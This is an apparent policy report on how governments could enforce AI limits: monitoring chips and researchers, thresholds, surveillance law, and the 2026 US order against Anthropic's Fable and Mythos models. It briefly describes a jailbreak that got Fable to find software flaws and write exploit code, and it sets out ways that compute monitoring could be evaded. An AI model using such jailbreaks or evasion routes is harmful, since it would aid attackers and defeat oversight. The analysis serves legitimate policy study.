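Sampling works well against large runs. Suppose a developer secretly uses 10,000 chips out of a million for a run, and every chip involved holds evidence of it. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used. If the secret run needs only 100 chips, inspectors must check about 30,000 for the same chance.

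Belfield describes an even less intrusive check, which he credits to Shavit. An auditor sends puzzles to random chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is running.

Shavit called the scheme a high-level design and listed the technical problems that had to be solved before it could work. Researchers have since designed chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, devices that infer a chip's activity from its power use and network traffic, and cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained. These are still only parts of a system, and no government appears to operate a complete one. Scher writes that some mechanisms for checking research are not ready to use either.

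Older methods could fill the gap, though they are more intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a monitoring system they consider sufficient, which starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips and adds tamper-proof cameras. The draft halt agreement would also let officials limit the speed of the connections between chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slower connections hinder training but still allow a model to answer questions.

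None of this helps if inspectors do not know that a data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and may miss smaller ones. Officials could look for the smaller sites through electricity records, building permits and informants, but these sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

### Monitoring researchers

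Research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. The draft halt agreement would still restrict research, and Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance.

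Some of these measures would add little to the monitoring that employees of large companies already accept. Researchers would register controlled projects in advance and keep records. Software would scan a company's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research, so inspectors would never see the company's secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the software had scanned all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

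Other methods resemble counter-espionage. Inspectors would oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Intelligence agencies would follow people with the right skills, and undercover officers would offer them illegal jobs to see who accepted. Scher also includes lie-detector tests, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require for their own staff. But scientists have not established that the tests work for screening, and American law has barred most private employers from using them since 1988.

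Surveillance would cover thousands of people if it were limited to technical staff at frontier developers, and tens of millions if it included all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

Monitoring would not have to catch everyone. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret researcher would eventually need more chips to test ideas at scale, and would become easier to find. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. AI systems may take over much of the research. Inspectors could then monitor software instead of people, which raises fewer objections, but software is far easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

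### How quickly a threshold loses its hold

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. If a government sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because training runs of that size produce a dangerous model, five years later a developer could train an equally dangerous one with a thirty-second as much compute, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a sixth of what GPT-4 took, and the law would not cover the training run.

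The government can lower the threshold each year, but then it has many more sites to watch. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could fill at most about 2,000 sites of that size, and the real number is much smaller because the largest data centres hold far more chips. If a run needs only 313 chips, the same chips could fill almost 65,000 sites.

The rate of decline greatly affects how many chips a run will need later. The table starts with a run that needs 100,000 H100s for three months and gives the number that would do the same job in the same time at later dates. MIRI's draft treaty cites the faster rate.

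| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement halves yearly | Chips needed if it falls to a third yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 11,100 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 412 |
| 8 | 391 | 15 |

The run needs fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably detect after 3.3 years at the slower rate and 2.1 years at the faster one. It fits on 16 chips, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unsupervised, after about 12.6 years at the slower rate and 8 years at the faster one.

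### The dispute over surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are harmless or useful technologies, but one might destroy any civilisation that draws it, unless that civilisation is exceptionally good at policing itself. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to use it, and arresting them afterwards would be too late.

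Only near-total monitoring might prevent that. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. Software scans the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send the police. He does not claim that such a technology exists, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse these powers.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. He argued that an indefinite pause would need ever harsher global control because chips and algorithms keep improving. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, better hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level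 AI, and Barnett put their cost at around $1 million.

He also doubts that countries would cooperate. Most governments would gain from eliminating tax havens, yet they have failed to do so, and a country that broke an AI pause might become far richer than any tax haven. He tentatively concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that.

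Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material without mass surveillance of their citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites. As long as dangerous training needs tens of thousands of chips, AI inspectors would need to watch only a few hundred large data centres, and most people would never encounter an inspector.

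Which argument is stronger depends on how long a pause lasts. Barnett's is weak against a three-year pause, because large data centres would probably remain the main concern for that long. Over 30 years, the nuclear comparison becomes weak unless something stops the computing requirement from falling. Uranium enrichment has become easier over the decades, but a bomb still needs kilograms of material that is hard to make. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar minimum. Barnett suggests that any minimum could be very low, since the human brain runs on about 12 watts.

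Governments could try to slow the decline by restricting research. If each halving took ten years instead of one, the run in the table would stay visible to satellites for 33 years. But restricting research means monitoring researchers, which is much more intrusive than inspecting data centres. For a long pause, governments would therefore have to monitor either tens of thousands of specialists closely from the start or, later, everyone who owns a few powerful computers. Scher and colleagues choose the first option, which might spare the general public if restricting specialists does slow progress.

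The nuclear comparison would also weaken if better training methods let developers link many small clusters over the internet, because inspectors could no longer rely on finding one large building.

### Searches, secrecy and mission creep

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a breach by showing that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan. Regular inspections of data centres could probably work the same way.

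Inspections without a warrant are harder to justify. The Court allows them in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it noted that it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and scrapping cars. It refused to add hotels. It also struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because they had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law that made cloud companies hand over customer records could face the same challenge unless it gave them that chance.

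Individual researchers have stronger protection. To search someone's home for evidence of a crime, the police normally need a warrant based on probable cause, and skill in machine learning does not establish probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also required a warrant for a week or more of a suspect's phone-location records, even though the phone company held them. Continuously tracking thousands of scientists who are not suspected of anything would be very hard to reconcile with that decision. Researchers who agree to monitoring as a condition of their job, as people with security clearances do, would have weaker grounds to object.

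Secrecy makes surveillance hard to challenge. After 2001 the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, relying on a law that let it demand records relevant to an investigation. A special court approved the programme in closed hearings. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013 by leaking classified documents, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. An official oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Officials monitoring AI would also have reasons for secrecy, since publishing their methods would help people evade detection and could expose companies' designs.

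Officials can also start to use powers granted for serious purposes in trivial cases, which is known as mission creep. In 2008, Poole council in England followed a family for three weeks to check whether they lived near the school they had chosen for their daughter. The council used a surveillance law best known as a tool against terrorism and serious crime, and a tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

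Monitoring of AI could spread in a similar way. A system that can identify forbidden training can also identify a model that criticises the government, and a government that licenses AI systems could refuse a licence to one whose answers it disliked. The less intrusive designs limit this danger, because a location check or a puzzle reveals nothing about what people say to a model. But governments may not choose those designs, especially if a more intrusive one is ready sooner. The draft treaty would also allow hardware that lets officials switch off chips remotely. Legislators could forbid using the switches for anything except enforcing the treaty, but a later government could repeal that law and use the switches already installed.

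## Whether governments will use their powers, and within the law

Finally, enforcement requires an authority willing to act. A government may overlook a breach because it wants the technology, or it may use a safety power to pursue a political quarrel. The best evidence on both dangers comes from the US government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026.

### The order of 12 June

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

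Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier, with filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend software against attack.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At the time, Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) linked the order to a different jailbreak, which someone had posted on X on 10 June.

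The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same attack code, including China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

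Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable resumed the next day.

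Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. According to Fortune, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader aim than repairing a filter and is not defined in any statute.

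### Whether access to a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. Officials had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

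The letter's lawfulness is doubtful, because offering access to a model may not be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover sending or taking an item out of the country, and also "deemed exports", which means releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. An engineer in California who gives a Brazilian colleague the plans for a controlled radar has, in law, exported them to Brazil.

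Someone who uses Fable sends questions to a model running on a server and gets answers back, but never receives the model itself. Under the department's own 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Officials have also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules do not cover. An employee who works directly with the model's weights is a clearer case of release, but very few of Anthropic's users have that kind of access.

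The government could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its machine-readable object code. Engineers can sometimes do that, but it is slow and difficult, and the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than recovering source code.

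Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might count as technology, which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But the letter named the two models, not particular answers. The provision it cited also concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied equally to civilians in countries not on the list, such as Canada.

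Congress seems to have doubted that existing law reached this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided the question.

### What the order achieved

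Anthropic obeyed at once, although it disagreed with the order and had a respectable legal argument against it. Wilfully breaking American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the month before. Its cloud providers could also have cut off access to the models on their own. That same night, Amazon's cloud division said it was revoking access in every region at Anthropic's request. The order worked because Anthropic did not wait for a judge, even though it was doubtful that the first link in the enforcement chain, a rule that covers the conduct, was in place.

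The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not stop development. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and OpenAI released three new models in July after showing them to the government, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The order also did not address the agent intrusions of 2026, which came from developers' own tests and not from public use of a model.

An order like this also has no force against a foreign developer, so the Commerce Department could not have used one to shut down Kimi, whose developer is in Beijing.

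Mark and Scher found that courts usually accept a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. Anthropic received a prompt decision, but the department published no standard, gave no hearing beforehand and did not explain why it had singled out one company. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any trusted process for evaluating frontier models, which leaves officials with only emergency controls and private pressure.

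The order can be defended on the grounds that an official who believes a public model can help attack banks cannot spend 240 days writing a rule, and that the pressure did produce a stronger filter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself called for compulsory outside testing two days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

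### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the June order continued an older dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The label barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models on the military's terms. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

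Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The government appealed. Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under a different procurement law, in an appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts despite the injunction, and it was still fighting the blacklisting in mid-June.

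Some evidence links the two disputes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. But a different department issued the order, and relations with parts of the government had been improving. The controls also lasted only 18 days, when an official who wanted to ruin the company could have kept them in place for longer.

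The government penalised Anthropic in February for keeping safeguards that the military wanted removed, and in June for having safeguards that were too weak. An administration could sincerely hold both views, since it might trust its own soldiers but not foreign hackers. But a developer would learn from the two cases that it is risky to refuse the government, rather than that it is risky to build an unsafe model.

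### The state as customer and developer

A government that buys and builds AI has reasons to be lenient with the companies that supply it. The United States faced a similar conflict with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear technology from 1946, and later both promoted nuclear power stations and regulated their safety. Critics complained that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the federal government, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies sell abroad.

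Governments also exempt themselves from many of their own rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but member states can allow it for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. Police forces register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. In the United States, Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

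Some exemptions are reasonable, since an army cannot publish the weaknesses of its defences, but they leave some of the most dangerous uses of AI uncovered. If a frontier developer built a hacking agent solely for an intelligence agency, the Act's testing and reporting rules might not apply.

Early access to models also creates a conflict of interest. Officials who test whether a new model can break into common software learn how to break in themselves, and must decide whether to tell the software's maker. The US National Security Agency once found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a few weeks later attackers used it to launch WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. The government might similarly prefer to keep a model's dangerous capability for its own use rather than have the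 developer remove it.

### Why legislatures hesitate

Legislators worry most openly about China. If testing delays an American model by six months, and Chinese developers are about six months behind, the United States could lose its lead. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Yet a government can also damage its own lead by acting abruptly, as the June order showed. Rozenshtein warns that controls based on nationality would make it hard for American companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. Foreign governments that saw Washington switch off a model have more reason to develop their own or buy elsewhere.

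Governments also make money from AI. California taxes capital gains as ordinary income, at up to 13.3 percent. If its residents made $100 billion in gains by selling shares in a newly listed AI company, the state could collect about $13 billion, roughly a twentieth of its annual general budget. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for giving the federal government 25 percent of the revenue. If the government enforced a stricter control that blocked $10 billion of these sales, it would lose $2.5 billion.

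Share prices add to the pressure because voters with pensions own many shares in technology companies. These companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026).

The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 for the midterms. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races through groups of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

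These sums are large by political standards but small for the companies. OpenAI planned to spend about $137 million a day on computing power in 2026, so one day's budget would have covered everything Leading the Future raised in 2025. A donation is an excellent investment for a developer if it helps prevent a rule that would cost the company billions of dollars.

Political spending can work by frightening legislators as well as by defeating them. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The cryptocurrency industry had set an example in 2024, when its groups spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, and he lost. The next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won his state easily, but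 his colleagues had seen that opposing the industry could put their own seats at risk.

Such money does not always decide elections. Democrats, who have generally been more willing to regulate AI companies, won control of both chambers in November. But Klaassen and colleagues note that AI was rarely a major issue in the campaign.

### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

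The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. A press release from Obernolte's office says coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. The bill could therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which California's revenue test would exclude.

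Senators have discussed a stronger draft bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This would explicitly give the government a version of the power it improvised in June. The negotiators are the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who insists that developers work with government experts to test their models.

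In early September, the Senate draft seemed the most likely route to a law in 2026, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
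|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, audits and incident reports | In House committees since 23 July; sponsors revising it in November |
| Senate draft | Create a duty of care and a power to block models | No published text; talks stalled in late September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models | Introduced in the House |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced in the House |
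| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote use | Passed the House in January |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development | Proposed by Senator Sanders |

Any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse. Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote, but President Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. So a law on frontier AI will probably need to include something the White House wants, and the most obvious candidate is a limit on state laws.

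### The fight over state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress might remove the only existing rules and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

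The administration then tried to achieve much of this without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

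EPIC's legal point is strong, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state's statute. But a legal threat can sway a state even if it would fail in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had ruled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports, however, that more of the other states were regulating AI six months after the order.

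The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have gradually scaled back their plan to override state AI laws. Their June 2026 draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July bars states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports it. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed that federal law set a minimum standard and allow stricter state laws.

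Suppose a federal law required developers to report every serious incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If the federal rule were a ceiling, California could no longer demand a report within 24 hours. If it were a floor, California could keep its 24-hour deadline, and the federal deadline would replace only the 15-day one. The laws are harder to compare when one requires faster reports and the other requires better audits. Somebody would have to decide which law protects people more, and developers could spend years disputing that in court.

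### Whether a crisis would supply the will

Sceptics think political will is what governments are most likely to lack, and the record in Congress supports them. Some advocates of regulation reply that a disaster would quickly change this. The summer of 2026 was a modest test of that claim. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, and California later sued. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the Kill Switch Act, according to Lieu's office. But Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the Senate bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, and the talks stalled the following month.

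The incident therefore led officials to use existing powers but did not produce a new federal law. It was also a mild crisis, in which nobody died and most voters lost nothing.

Larger shocks have had very different results. In 1962 a bill to tighten American drug regulation was struggling in Congress when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed a strengthened bill within months, and companies have since had to prove that a drug works before selling it. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, most Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate rejected them four months later, when 54 senators voted in favour and 60 votes were needed.

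Public alarm was intense in both cases. The drug bill had been through long hearings, and the drug industry's resistance weakened. Gun owners' organisations, however, kept fighting and could punish senators at the next election. AI developers now have the money for such a fight, but they are divided. Anthropic funds candidates who favour safeguards and has asked for binding rules, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable models may become. After a serious AI disaster, some of the industry might support a law that the rest opposed.

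A crisis can also produce a bad law. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few members had time to read it. The government later stretched one section of the act to justify the phone-records programme that Edward Snowden revealed. A frightened Congress might let officials switch off any AI model they considered dangerous, with no published standard and no appeal. Legislators could reduce that risk by settling the details of the Senate draft before a crisis, including who tests the models and how a company can appeal. A considered bill would then be ready if a disaster created enough support to pass it.
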